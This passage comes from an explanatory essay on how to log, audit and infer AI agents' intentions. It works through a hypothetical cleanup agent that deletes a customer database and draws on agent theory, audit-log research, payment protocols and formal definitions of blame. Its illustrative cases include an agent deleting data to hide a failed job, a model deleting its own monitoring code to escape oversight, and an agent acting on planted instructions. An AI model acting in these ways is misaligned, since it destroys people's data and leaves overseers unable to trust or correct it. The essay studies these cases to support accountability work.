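Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described how a working program could use these ideas in *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995). The program repeats a short cycle. If the cleaner were a BDI agent, the cycle would go roughly as follows:

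1. The cleaner takes in new events and updates its beliefs. It receives the planner's request and checks how full the disk is.
2. It searches its library of plans for those that suit the request and whose conditions hold according to its beliefs. One plan might apply to any cache larger than 200 GB.
3. It deliberates, which means that it chooses among these options.
4. It adds the chosen plan to its store of intentions.
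5. It carries out the next step of an intention, in this case the deletion.
6. It collects new events, drops any goals it has achieved or now believes impossible, and starts again.

At 22:07 the three stores would have differed between the three accounts of the deletion:

| Store | Mistaken cleaner | Cleaner that accepted the loss | Cleaner hiding a failed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The folder is a cache | The folder holds the live customer database | The folder holds the botched compression output |
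| Desires | Free 200 GB; keep customer data safe | Free 200 GB; keep customer data safe, but with lower priority | Free 200 GB; keep the botched run out of sight |
| Intentions | Delete the folder to free space | Delete the folder to free space | Delete the folder to remove the botched output |

The mistaken cleaner and the one that accepted the loss have the same intention and differ only in their beliefs and priorities. A company that recorded only intentions could identify the cleaner that was hiding something, but could not tell an innocent mistake from indifference to the customers' data. The argument for recording intentions therefore also supports recording the beliefs behind them.

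Such a record is unusually strong evidence because the program acts by looking up the stored intention and carrying out its next step. If someone changed a cleanup program's entry from "delete this folder" to "compress this folder", the program would compress the folder. By contrast, a person's actions can differ from what they wrote in their diary, and a language model's actions can differ from the purpose it wrote down beforehand.

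The record still has to be an accurate copy of what the program used, and the names in it may mislead, because the program does not depend on what they mean in English. Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then took the names as evidence of what the programs could do. Similarly, a programmer might write a plan labelled "free space" that deletes the remains of failed jobs first. The cleaner would then conceal failures without any entry for concealment in its stores, and an investigator would have to read the plan itself to find out.

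### Answering for a decision

A record is of little use unless someone can question it. Cranefield and colleagues list what an agent of this kind needs before others can hold it to account. It must be answerable for its past decisions and aware of what others expect of it, including that they may impose a sanction if it does badly. It must also be able to argue, because the other party may challenge its beliefs, plans and values over several exchanges. Afterwards it must be able to change how it reasons, for instance by adopting a better plan that its principal has sent it. An agent whose actions affect people also needs information about which human values matter most to the people it serves.

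Their paper formally defines only answerability. If the principal asks a question within an agreed scope, the agent is obliged to give a valid reply within a fixed time. The agreement also sets how far back the questions may reach, and so how long the agent must keep its records. The reply must follow from a trace of the agent's reasoning, which must include failed plans and the options it rejected. In the case of the lost database, for example, if the cleaner had found 200 GB of old installation files on the same disk and passed them over, the company would want to know why.

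A valid reply consists of an answer and reasons from the trace. At least some of the reasons must be necessary, meaning that the answer would not follow without them. This definition allows some misleading replies. Suppose the deletion served both of the hiding cleaner's goals, and the company asks for one goal that the deletion served. The answer "freeing space" follows from the trace, and would not follow without the entries about free space, so the reply is valid even though it omits the concealment. Cranefield and colleagues accept that their definition does not fully specify the reasons an agent should give, and they expect the two parties to need a series of questions. An investigator who can read the trace directly does not have to guess which question to ask next.

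### Promises between agents

An investigator can read a BDI agent's stores only with access to the program's internals. Mark Burgess proposed Promise Theory in 2004 for CFEngine, a system of autonomous agents that manages computers in data centres. The theory assumes that agents have no such access to one another. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. The planner cannot promise that the disk will have 200 GB free, because that depends on the cleaner. It can promise to ask, and the cleaner can promise to free the space. An offer has an effect only if the other agent promises to accept it. Burgess uses the term "imposition" for an attempt to make another agent act without its agreement.

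A promise gives other agents something to compare with what happens, but it is not a guarantee. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) adds that the declaration itself may be inaccurate. Each agent that knows of a promise judges for itself whether the promiser has kept it, so two agents may disagree.

That judgement can require information from inside the agent. Burgess (2020), in *Information and Causality in Promise Theory*, points out that a promise to behave in some way does not include a promise to let others observe the internal states needed to check it. If the cleaner had promised to delete only caches, anyone who knew what the folder contained could establish that it broke the promise. If it had promised to delete only what it believed to be caches, the mistaken cleaner would have kept the promise and the other two would have broken it, but only someone with access to the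 cleaner's beliefs could tell which had happened.

Not all of Burgess's recent definitions of intent support recording it. In his paper on cooperation, intent is the selection of one course of action from several because its outcome satisfies certain constraints. A single deletion can fit this definition. *Quantitative Promise Theory*, published a month or two later, defines intent as a persistent bias in behaviour, seen as a stable pattern over a period much longer than any single event. By that definition, one deletion cannot establish what the cleaner intended, and a note written beside it would only be a claim about the pattern. A long history in which the cleaner tended to delete folders where its own jobs had failed would be better evidence. Burgess suggests that a quantitative theory might be used to infer an agent's intent by observing the agent over time, which brings him close to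 those who think investigators can work intentions out.

### What a log must contain

Burgess (2019), in *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems*, argues that someone can use a log to trace an event back to its causes only if the log has complete labels showing where each entry came from and each significant event points to the previous significant event. An event is significant if it marks an intentional change or an unintended departure from the expected state.

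Most logging services do not work this way. They merge messages from many programs into one stream, in order of arrival. Timestamps do not reliably show which events caused which, because clocks differ between computers and an earlier event did not necessarily cause a later one. If the messages also lack labels, nobody can reliably separate them again. Burgess compares this to working out which vegetables are in a mash without the recipe.

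Every line in the log of the lost database includes the agent's name, but no entry links the deletion at 22:07 to the request at 22:04. A cleaner that deleted the largest folder at 22:07 every evening would have left the same entries. The causal model of that night included the assumption that the cleaner would not have acted without the request. A pointer from the deletion to the request would have given an investigator some evidence for that assumption.

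Even a log that meets Burgess's conditions does not, in general, let anyone reconstruct an agent's earlier state. Burgess writes that we can trace a river to its source without being able to make it flow backwards. This supports the third premise of the argument for recording intentions. The cleaner's beliefs at 22:07 were part of its state, so if nobody stored them then, the history of events may not be enough to recover them.

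The same paper describes a logging library that lets programmers attach an intent to an event. In its example, the intent is to open a particular file, which is the next step but not the purpose. Such an entry for the cleaner would read "delete /disk2/shop_tmp" in all three cases. The entry would have to include the reason for the deletion to distinguish them.

### The Downstream Principle

Promise Theory also has a rule for assigning responsibility, the Downstream Principle. An agent is downstream of another if it receives what the other offers. Burgess argues that the receiver has the final say over the outcome, and is therefore responsible for it, because it can refuse the offer or use it differently. Under this principle, if a provider breaks its promise, the receiver should have allowed for that possibility.

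The cleaner was downstream of the planner's request. It is responsible for accepting the task, because it could have refused, and for choosing what to delete, because the request did not name a folder. When the cleaner reported that it had freed 214 GB, the planner became the receiver, and it is responsible for accepting that report without asking the cleaner what it had deleted. The next morning, the planner and the company were downstream of the backup agent, whose copies they had relied on.

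In his paper on legal responsibility, Burgess uses this principle to hold the program around a language model responsible for acting on the model's reply. He also applies it to users, who have the final responsibility for having used the service at all. If a tool misreports its results, the agent program is responsible for rejecting them. This seems too demanding when the program cannot detect the false report.

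The principle works well for identifying who could have interrupted a chain of events. But it can be applied without knowing what the cleaner intended, and it holds the cleaner responsible for the deletion in the same way whether the cleaner made a mistake or was hiding something. Burgess treats that difference as a matter of moral responsibility, which he regards as a human judgement about good or bad intent that only norms or laws can formalize.

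The legal paper gives intention a larger role. Burgess asks whose intentions an agent carries when it acts for others, since they may come from its programming, its training or its own reasoning. He thinks that when a system combines software from several firms, it may be impossible to trace a decision to any particular person. Investigators could still find the source of the behaviour if they had a fixed and sufficiently detailed record of what each part had promised. Evidence that someone had run an agent under negligent policies about what it offered or accepted might also shift the blame. Even so, he expects that many cases will not yield a single culprit and will end in a compromise based on what several agents implicitly intended.

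### Users without an alternative

The main objection to the Downstream Principle is that it burdens users who had no real alternative. The company's customers were downstream of everything that happened that night, but they could not inspect the backups or keep their own copy of the database. Burgess concedes that there may be no obvious alternative to a provider, and that an agent with no choice has in effect promised away its independence. He still holds users responsible for using a service, because nobody forced them to. That position is hard to reconcile with his definition of causal responsibility, which refers to an agent's freedom to obtain the service elsewhere. If the customers had no such freedom, the definition gives little reason to hold them responsible.

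Part of his answer is redundancy, where receivers protect themselves by accepting the same service from several providers, so that one broken promise does no great harm. This is sound advice for PocketOS, which would have kept its data if a second provider had held a good copy. The copies have to be independent, because PocketOS lost its backups along with its live data. Redundancy is less useful to customers further down the chain. A car rental firm that used PocketOS for its bookings could hardly have run a second booking system alongside it.

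Conditional promises are a better answer for these customers. Suppose the company promises to keep their data safe provided that the backup agent keeps a good copy. In Promise Theory, this promise is incomplete until the company also promises to obtain such a copy. Once the company has made both promises, Burgess assigns responsibility by default to the agent that the customer deals with directly, even if another agent does the work. The customers can then turn to the company without finding out which program deleted what. This meets much of the objection, but it places responsibility on the provider, which the legal paper warns will end in "frustration and conflict".

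Complete assurance also requires many promises. If every agent in a chain promises its part to every other, the number of promises grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, so a chain ten times as long needs roughly a hundred times as many. Burgess observes that people often decide to trust the chain because checking it would take too much effort. Customers who do so are again relying on promises they cannot check.

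## What a record of intentions contains

A record of intentions is useful as evidence only if someone can compare it with what happened. A note reading "tidying disk 2" would be too vague to help the company. The ten fields described here are modelling choices about what an entry should contain, and no existing format requires all of them.

### Ten fields

The first field is the goal. With the goal on record, others can ask whether the agent achieved it and whether it should have been pursuing it. Choosing the level of detail is hard. An agent might delete a folder to free space, and free space to keep a shop running. It could truthfully record any of these as its goal, so an agent with something to hide could choose the description that reveals least. One workable rule is to record the goal that came from the principal and any goal that the agent added.

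That rule requires a field that records who set each goal. If the planner set it, the entry should point to the planner's request, so that an investigator can trace the goal back through the chain of requests and see where it changed. Investigators should look more closely at any goal that the cleaner set for itself.

The plan lists the steps the agent intends to take. An investigator can compare it with the event log to find steps the agent skipped, added or got wrong. The expected effects are the changes that should follow if the plan works, stated specifically enough to test.

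Foreseen side effects need their own field so that readers can distinguish a loss the agent accepted from one that surprised it. The record also includes the beliefs the agent relied on, meaning those that changed its choice. These help with repair because they show where a mistake came from.

These two fields are also the easiest to distort. Agents have a reason to leave the side effects blank if the company punishes them for harm they foresaw, and to list every conceivable risk if it punishes them for harm they failed to foresee. A list that long will make it hard to find the risk that mattered.

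A record of intentions lists the alternatives the agent rejected and its reasons. The list should include only options the agent actually considered, or it would never end. The record also states the limits the agent agreed to work within, such as touching nothing outside disk 2, so that anyone can later check whether the agent kept to them.

The last two fields record when the agent committed to the plan and any later changes. Before the commitment time, the agent was only considering the plan. Later changes should go in new entries that leave the old ones in place, because an agent that could overwrite its recorded goal could change it to match whatever happened.

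Storage is a minor cost. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident logging system that adds 512 bytes per event, or about 51 MB for 100,000 events. An intention entry would be longer, generating it with a language model would take time and money, and somebody would have to read it. So a company could reasonably ask for full entries only when an agent takes on a task or is about to do something irreversible.

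Privacy is a more serious problem. An agent that explains why it refused a refund may quote the customer's file, which makes a log of such explanations a target for theft. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data-protection rules that limit what a company may keep, but they do not resolve the conflict. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. This protection fails if a court makes the operator hand over the key from which a whole batch of event keys is derived.

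### Checkable effects, written beforehand

Suppose the cleaner had written that it expected to "clean up disk 2 safely". After the loss, the company and whoever built the cleaner could argue indefinitely about whether that expectation had come true. Two conditions would have settled the matter:

```
by 22:10   disk 2 has at least 200 GB more free space than at 22:04
by 22:10   the shop can still read every customer record it had at 22:04
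```

The cleaner met the first condition but not the second, which would also have forced it to consider the customer data. If an entry doesn't mention the data, an investigator cannot tell whether the cleaner considered the data and saw no danger or never considered the data at all. The builders therefore have to decide in advance what every entry must cover.

Nian and colleagues prove a related result about rules. An auditor who checks a rule against a log can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log contains too little information to tell. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the auditor cannot tell, however many events the log holds. For example, an auditor could not tell from the four-line log of the lost database whether the cleaner obeyed a rule to delete only folders it believed to be caches.

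The entry has to come before the action because afterwards its author may know the result. By 06:31 anyone could have written that the cleaner expected the data to survive. The program around the language model can enforce the order by refusing to run a tool call until the entry exists. This check can be quick. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program some of them developed, which intercepts each tool call and checks it against a set of rules. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply. Asking the model to state an intention, which Aegis does not do, would take longer than the check.

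The log must also preserve the order of its entries. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests. Adding this protection later is less useful, because a signature on an old log cannot prove that nobody changed it before signing. A hash chain also does not make an entry true. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system cannot guarantee the truth of anything written after an attacker takes control of the agent's computer.

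### Three records of one deletion

Suppose each of the three possible cleaners filled in its entry honestly just before the deletion, and the disk also held enough old installation files that deleting them would have freed the 200 GB.

| Field | Mistaken cleaner | Cleaner that accepted the loss | Cleaner hiding a failed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Free 200 GB | Free 200 GB | Free 200 GB; get rid of the botched compression output |
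| Who set it | Planner | Planner | Planner; the cleaner itself |
| Plan | Delete /disk2/shop_tmp | Delete /disk2/shop_tmp | Delete /disk2/shop_tmp |
| Expected effects | 200 GB more free space | 200 GB more free space | 200 GB more free space; no botched output on disk 2 |
| Foreseen side effects | Shop runs slowly until it rebuilds the cache | Live customer data gone | None |
| Beliefs relied on | Folder is a cache | Folder holds the live customer database | Folder holds the botched output; other contents unchecked |
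| Alternatives rejected | None considered | Installation files: more work to delete | Installation files: botched output would remain |
| Limits accepted | Touch nothing outside disk 2 | Touch nothing outside disk 2 | Touch nothing outside disk 2 |
| Time of commitment | 22:06 | 22:06 | 22:06 |
| Later changes | None | None | None |

The goal shows which cleaner was hiding something, and the foreseen side effects distinguish the mistaken cleaner from the one that accepted the loss. The beliefs differ in all three columns, but they suggest concealment only when combined with the goal, because a cleaner that knew the folder held botched output might have deleted it openly as rubbish. The rejected alternatives also point to concealment, since the third cleaner's reason for leaving the installation files alone makes sense only if it wanted the output gone.

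A dishonest cleaner would copy the first column, but the company would still have a specific claim to check. If an earlier log showed that the same cleaner had written its compression output to that folder two days before, its stated belief that the folder was a cache would be hard to accept. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents' entries are truthful.

### Intended and caused

An investigator with both an intention record and a causal analysis can ask whether the agent intended a given outcome and whether the agent's action caused it.

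| | The action caused the outcome | The action did not cause the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent intended the outcome | The hiding cleaner deletes the folder, and the botched output is gone | A cleaner tries to destroy the customer database, but the storage service refuses the command |
| The agent did not intend the outcome | The mistaken cleaner deletes the folder, and the customer data are gone | The planner tries to restore the database at 06:31, when the data are already gone |

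Causal analysis helps least when an intended harm fails. The company still has its data, so there is no loss to explain, and the cleaner's degree of responsibility is 0. The event log would have one line for the refused deletion, which would look like a routine permissions error. The cleaner might record its plan to destroy the database, unlikely as that may seem, if it had picked up the instruction from a web page planted by an attacker. If it also recorded where the instruction came from, the company would know that it had been attacked.

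An agent can also intend an outcome that something else causes. In the earlier variant, the archiver requested the same folder two minutes after the cleaner had deleted it. If the archiver intended to destroy the data, the outcome it intended occurred, but the archiver did not cause it.

The table classifies outcomes rather than agents, so the hiding cleaner's single deletion falls into two cells, one for the botched output and one for the customer data. The table also leaves out foresight, so the loss that one cleaner accepted falls into the same cell as the loss that the mistaken cleaner caused. An investigator who wants to treat the two cleaners differently needs the field for foreseen side effects.

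### Plans in provenance records

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for recording provenance, meaning how a piece of data or some other thing came about. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes this history in terms of entities, activities and agents. It also has an optional place for a plan, which it defines as a set of steps "intended by one or more agents to achieve some goals". In a simplified form of its notation, the cleanup would look like this:

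```
agent(cleaner, [type = SoftwareAgent])
entity(plan7, [type = Plan])
wasAssociatedWith(cleanup, cleaner, plan7)
actedOnBehalfOf(cleaner, planner, cleanup)
```

The third line makes the cleaner responsible for the cleanup and links it to a plan. A drafting-stage proposal in W3C's *PROV-ISSUE-203* noted that if the plan belonged to the activity as a whole, nobody could describe several agents following different plans. The published standard attaches the plan to the link between one agent and the activity, so the planner and the cleaner can each have their own. Later changes to a plan can be recorded as revised versions in its history.

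The standard has no attributes specific to plans, so it has no field for the goal, the expected effects or the beliefs behind them. All three cleaners could have the same plan7. The last line of the example records that the cleaner acted for the planner, but W3C deliberately leaves open how much responsibility each bears. Users can add their own attributes, and some researchers have built more detailed vocabularies. One of these, EP-Plan, introduced in *Semantic Modelling of Plans and Execution Traces of IoT Systems*, links plans to records of what happened and can describe a plan's constraints and rationale.

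### Signed mandates for payments

Payment protocols already record the user's intentions, not the agent's, in a form that software can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let a shopping agent prove that its user had authorised a purchase. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, the original design used three signed records that travel with the transaction: an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. Version 0.2, which Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates to April 2026, was still current in late August. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has only two types of mandate, checkout and payment, and each can be open or closed.

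An open mandate contains conditions that the user sets in advance. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent states its interpretation of the request. The user approves this through an interface that does not rely on a language model, and signs the open mandate. When the price drops, the agent assembles an order and signs a closed mandate for exactly that order. The merchant's software checks the order against every condition in the open checkout mandate and returns a receipt. Anyone who adds a new type of condition to the protocol must also supply the procedure for evaluating it, so every condition can be checked. To protect the user's privacy, the agent may show each party only the conditions that party needs.

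In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. They do not record how the agent worked out what the user wanted, or why it chose one order over another. Suppose two shops sell the shoes for $80 and $95, and the agent buys the more expensive pair because its developer earns a commission. The order meets the user's condition, but neither mandate records the reason for the choice. Version 0.2 also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, where a user's intention is most likely to change.

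The planner's request to free 200 GB resembles an open mandate. It shows what the cleaner's principal wanted, and all three cleaners freed that much space. A signed request would prove who asked for the space, but it would not record why the cleaner chose that folder.

### Audit logs for agents

Audit tools for agents have the opposite gap. They record an agent's actions in detail but not its aims. The "intent" field in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system contains only the tool call that the model proposed. For the cleaner, the entry would be the command to delete the folder. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. These are good reasons not to store raw reasoning. They are weaker reasons not to store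 a short form with fixed fields, although the language model would still have to fill it in.

Designers who want to record an agent's reasons may still fail to do so. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an "action audit trail" that should capture why an agent decided to act as well as what happened, but its sample code stores only the time, the session, the action's name and phase, and any error details.

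*Auditable Agents* has the most developed measures. Nian and colleagues pair each of the five things an auditor must establish with two measures:

| What the auditor must establish | Measures |
|---|---|
| What happened | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the needed fields recoverable for each |
| In what context | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; amount of the run missing |
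| Whether it complied with policy | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay before a breach becomes detectable |
| Who was responsible | Share of actions traceable all the way back to whoever started them; average length of chain recovered |
| Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Strength of protection, from none to signed entries; time needed to verify it |

A log could get full marks on all ten without showing which of the three cleaners deleted the folder. Nian and colleagues describe each step by its type, input, output, time and context. They require only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect, so a missing goal does not lower the score. The measure for rules is more flexible. If the company had ten rules and one depended on what the cleaner believed, the company could use the log to settle at most 90% of them until somebody added a field for beliefs. Nian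 and colleagues have not yet audited a complete system with these measures, and their supporting experiments rely on tools they built themselves.

### Guidance and law

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further than these tools. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning traces, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. That covers much of the goal, plan, beliefs and alternatives fields. The list does not mention foreseen side effects or require the agent to write anything before it acts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. In the case of the lost database, that would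 be the company.

The guidance is not binding and may be hard to follow. Bengio and colleagues note that Google's approach includes intermediate reasoning steps only "where feasible", and they repeat its warning that attackers can target the logs themselves.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is binding law but requires less. High-risk AI systems must allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, monitor the systems after sale and oversee their operation. It does not require a record of goals or reasons. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that only frees disk space would probably not count as high-risk.

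## The view that intentions can be worked out from a model of the agent

No common tool or law requires agents to record their reasons, so investigators will usually have to work without such a record. Some researchers think investigators can still tell whether an agent intended an outcome by working out what it would have done if its action had not served that end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. She therefore waters them in order to make them grow. Someone who knows what Alice believes, what she wants and what else she could have done can work this out without asking her, and could in principle do the same for a program. If a cleaner agent wrote "removing cache" in its record to hide its purpose, that entry would not change the result.

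On this view, the right repair can depend on the agent's motive, though an engineer might say otherwise. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a hypothetical company whose model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to reduce delays, a simple text filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

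### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat moral responsibility as a combination of causation, blameworthiness and intention. They add what they call an epistemic state to structural causal models. It consists of probabilities, for how likely the agent thinks each possible state of the world is, and utilities, for how much the agent values each complete outcome.

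The degree of blameworthiness compares an action a with each alternative a' that the agent could have taken:

```
d(a, a')      =  max(0, P(outcome if a) - P(outcome if a'))
blame(a, a')  =  d(a, a')  x  (N - max(0, c(a') - c(a))) / N
blame(a)      =  the highest blame(a, a') over all alternatives
```

The first line measures how much more likely the action made the outcome. The second reduces the blame if the alternative would have had a higher cost for the agent. The cost of an action, c, can be effort, time or danger. Without this reduction, Bob would be fully blameworthy for Tom's death even if he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's cost reduces the blame.

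Suppose the cleaner that accepted the loss put the chance that deletion would lose the customer data at 0.9. Asking a person first would have carried no such risk but would have cost 1 more than deleting, with N set at 10. The cleaner that mistook the folder for a cache faced the same costs but put the chance at 0.02.

```
accepted the loss     0.9  x (10 - 1) / 10  =  0.81
mistaken              0.02 x (10 - 1) / 10  =  0.018
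```

These scores are relative to asking first. Doing nothing would also have kept the data safe, and if it had cost no more than deleting, the first cleaner's overall score would be 0.9. The overall score is 0.81 only if leaving the disk full counts as a cost of at least 1. If N is 100, the score relative to asking rises from 0.81 to 0.89. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to costs is partly subjective.

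The causal calculation gave the two cleaners the same degree of responsibility, so this measure captures a difference that the calculation did not show. It is also based on the decision as it stood beforehand, so the first cleaner would still score 0.81 if the storage service had refused the command and nothing had been lost.

The agent's own probabilities are not always the right ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it can harm patients with a heart condition. In both cases they would use the probability the person should have had. Likewise, if the mistaken cleaner could easily have looked inside the folder, an investigator could replace its 0.02 with 0.9, which would raise its score to that of the cleaner that knew. This is reasonable as a standard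 of care, but the score would no longer reflect what the cleaner believed.

Costs can also distort the comparison. Suppose the cleaner hiding a failed job also gave the deletion a 0.9 chance of losing the data. If asking had a cost of 1, this cleaner would score 0.81 as well. But asking might have exposed the failed job, and a modeller who counted exposure as a further cost of 6 would raise the total to 7 and reduce the score to 0.27. The cleaner would then be less blameworthy because it was hiding a failure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave it partly to the modeller to decide what counts as a cost, and a sensible modeller would exclude the cost of exposure.

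### Would the agent still have done it?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness, because blameworthiness does not depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. An agent intended an action if it had other options and expected none of them to turn out better. This definition excludes accidents. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, and is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis thought it very unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit him, so he intended neither the collision nor the death it caused.

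To test whether an agent intended to affect an outcome, we suppose that its actions could not change that outcome. If some alternative would then have been at least as good for the agent, it acted in order to affect the outcome. Of the results the agent thought possible, it intended the one it valued most. For example, a surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends to cure the patient even if the patient dies.

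We can apply the test to the cleaner that accepted the loss and the one hiding a failed job. Suppose both value the free space at 5 and the loss of the customer data at -1, so a 0.9 chance of losing the data subtracts 0.9. The hiding cleaner also values the disappearance of its botched output at 4. Deleting the folder is then worth 4.1 to the cleaner that accepted the loss and 8.1 to the hiding cleaner. Both would rather delete than ask, because asking subtracts 1 and the risk to the data subtracts only 0.9. The table gives the value of doing nothing if certain outcomes were settled anyway.

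| Settled whatever the cleaner does | Doing nothing, cleaner that accepted the loss (deleting: 4.1) | Doing nothing, hiding cleaner (deleting: 8.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 0 | 0 |
| The risk to the customer data | -0.9 | -0.9 |
| The space is free | 5 | 5 |
| The botched output is gone | 0 | 4 |
| The space is free and the output is gone | 5 | 9 |

Both cleaners would still have deleted the folder if the fate of the customer data had already been settled, so neither intended the loss. The cleaner that accepted the loss has no reason to delete the folder once the space is free. The hiding cleaner would still delete it if only the space were free or only the output were gone, and would stop only if both were true.

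Under a simple version of the test, the hiding cleaner would have intended neither the free space nor the missing output. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by testing sets of outcomes. An agent intends to affect every outcome in the smallest set that would change its choice, and here that set contains both. It excludes the customer data because those two outcomes are enough to change the choice. The two cleaners therefore have different intentions but the same blameworthiness for the loss, 0.81.

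The answer depends on which alternatives the investigator compares with the action. In the table, the alternative is doing nothing, which is a natural default. If we compare the deletion with removing the old installation files, which would have freed as much space but taken more work, freeing space no longer counts as something either cleaner intended. On that comparison, the cleaner that accepted the loss intended only to save itself work, while the hiding cleaner still intended to get rid of the output.

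The finding about what an agent intended also depends on the variables in the model. In a well-known puzzle, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it stops because it hits one person. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, it implies that the person who diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death, whereas a single variable for both implies that they intended the death. Similarly, a model with one variable for "the folder's contents are gone" would imply that the hiding cleaner intended to destroy the customer data. An investigator could choose that model without noticing that the choice determines the finding.

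An agent can also intend an outcome without being blameworthy for it. In a case based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that a third man would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. Jones intended Smith's death, but if the third man was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for it is 0, because nothing Jones did could make it less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this acceptable because nobody could really be certain that the third man would succeed.

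### What Ward and colleagues change

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of fixing the outcome and asking whether the agent would still act, but find two faults in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the intended result. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and benefits whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm but one it cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition picks out the best possible result, so it implies both that the algorithm intends the user to watch by falling asleep and that it does not intend the watching that its choice of videos produces.

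They repair the test by applying it to particular circumstances, which they call settings. The algorithm's intention that the user watch is limited to settings where holding that result fixed would remove a reason for its choice. As with outcomes, the definition excludes any setting that makes no difference, such as an evening when the user would have fallen asleep anyway.

This leads to the theorem that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. To prove this, suppose the agent believed that every alternative would have led to the same outcome in that setting. Fixing the outcome there would then change nothing, so the definition would have excluded the setting. Therefore, in the agent's model, at least one alternative would have avoided the outcome, and the decision passes the but-for test.

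The theorem concerns the world as the agent represents it. An event log showing that a cleaner's command failed therefore does not rule out bad intentions, since the cleaner may have expected the command to work. Evidence that the cleaner believed it had no influence over an outcome would show that it did not intend that outcome. The converse does not hold, because an agent can cause something, and know that it will, without intending it.

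Investigators can use a related result to rule out some intentions quickly. An agent can intend an outcome only if the causal model has a path from its decision to the outcome and from there to something the agent values. If nothing the cleaner valued depended on whether the botched output remained, it did not delete the folder to hide the output. If such a path exists, the intention is possible but not established.

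### A test of behaviour

Because an agent's beliefs and values are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. The investigator changes the agent's surroundings so that the outcome is guaranteed, then watches whether the agent acts differently. If it does, it intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with their belief-based definition if the agent chooses the best available policy under every such change and departs from its alternatives only when it gains by doing so.

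Their clearest demonstration uses agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on those levels, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. The two agents would have looked equally successful in the original levels.

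Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. In another trial, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then returned to "banana", as an agent with an intermediate goal should.

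The last trial is the most useful for an investigator because it went wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. By the test, this meant GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the new wording made it cautious rather than helpful.

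The added sentence settled the outcome and also gave the model new information, so either could explain the change in behaviour. An investigator who told the cleaner that its botched output was already gone would face the same problem, because the message would also reveal that somebody knew about the output. These few exchanges with an old model illustrate the definition but cannot show how often the test gets the right answer.

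### Later tests

The test is also very permissive. Ward and colleagues concede that it may apply to any system that adapts. For example, a thermostat that turns off the heating when sunshine has warmed the room would count as having an intention.

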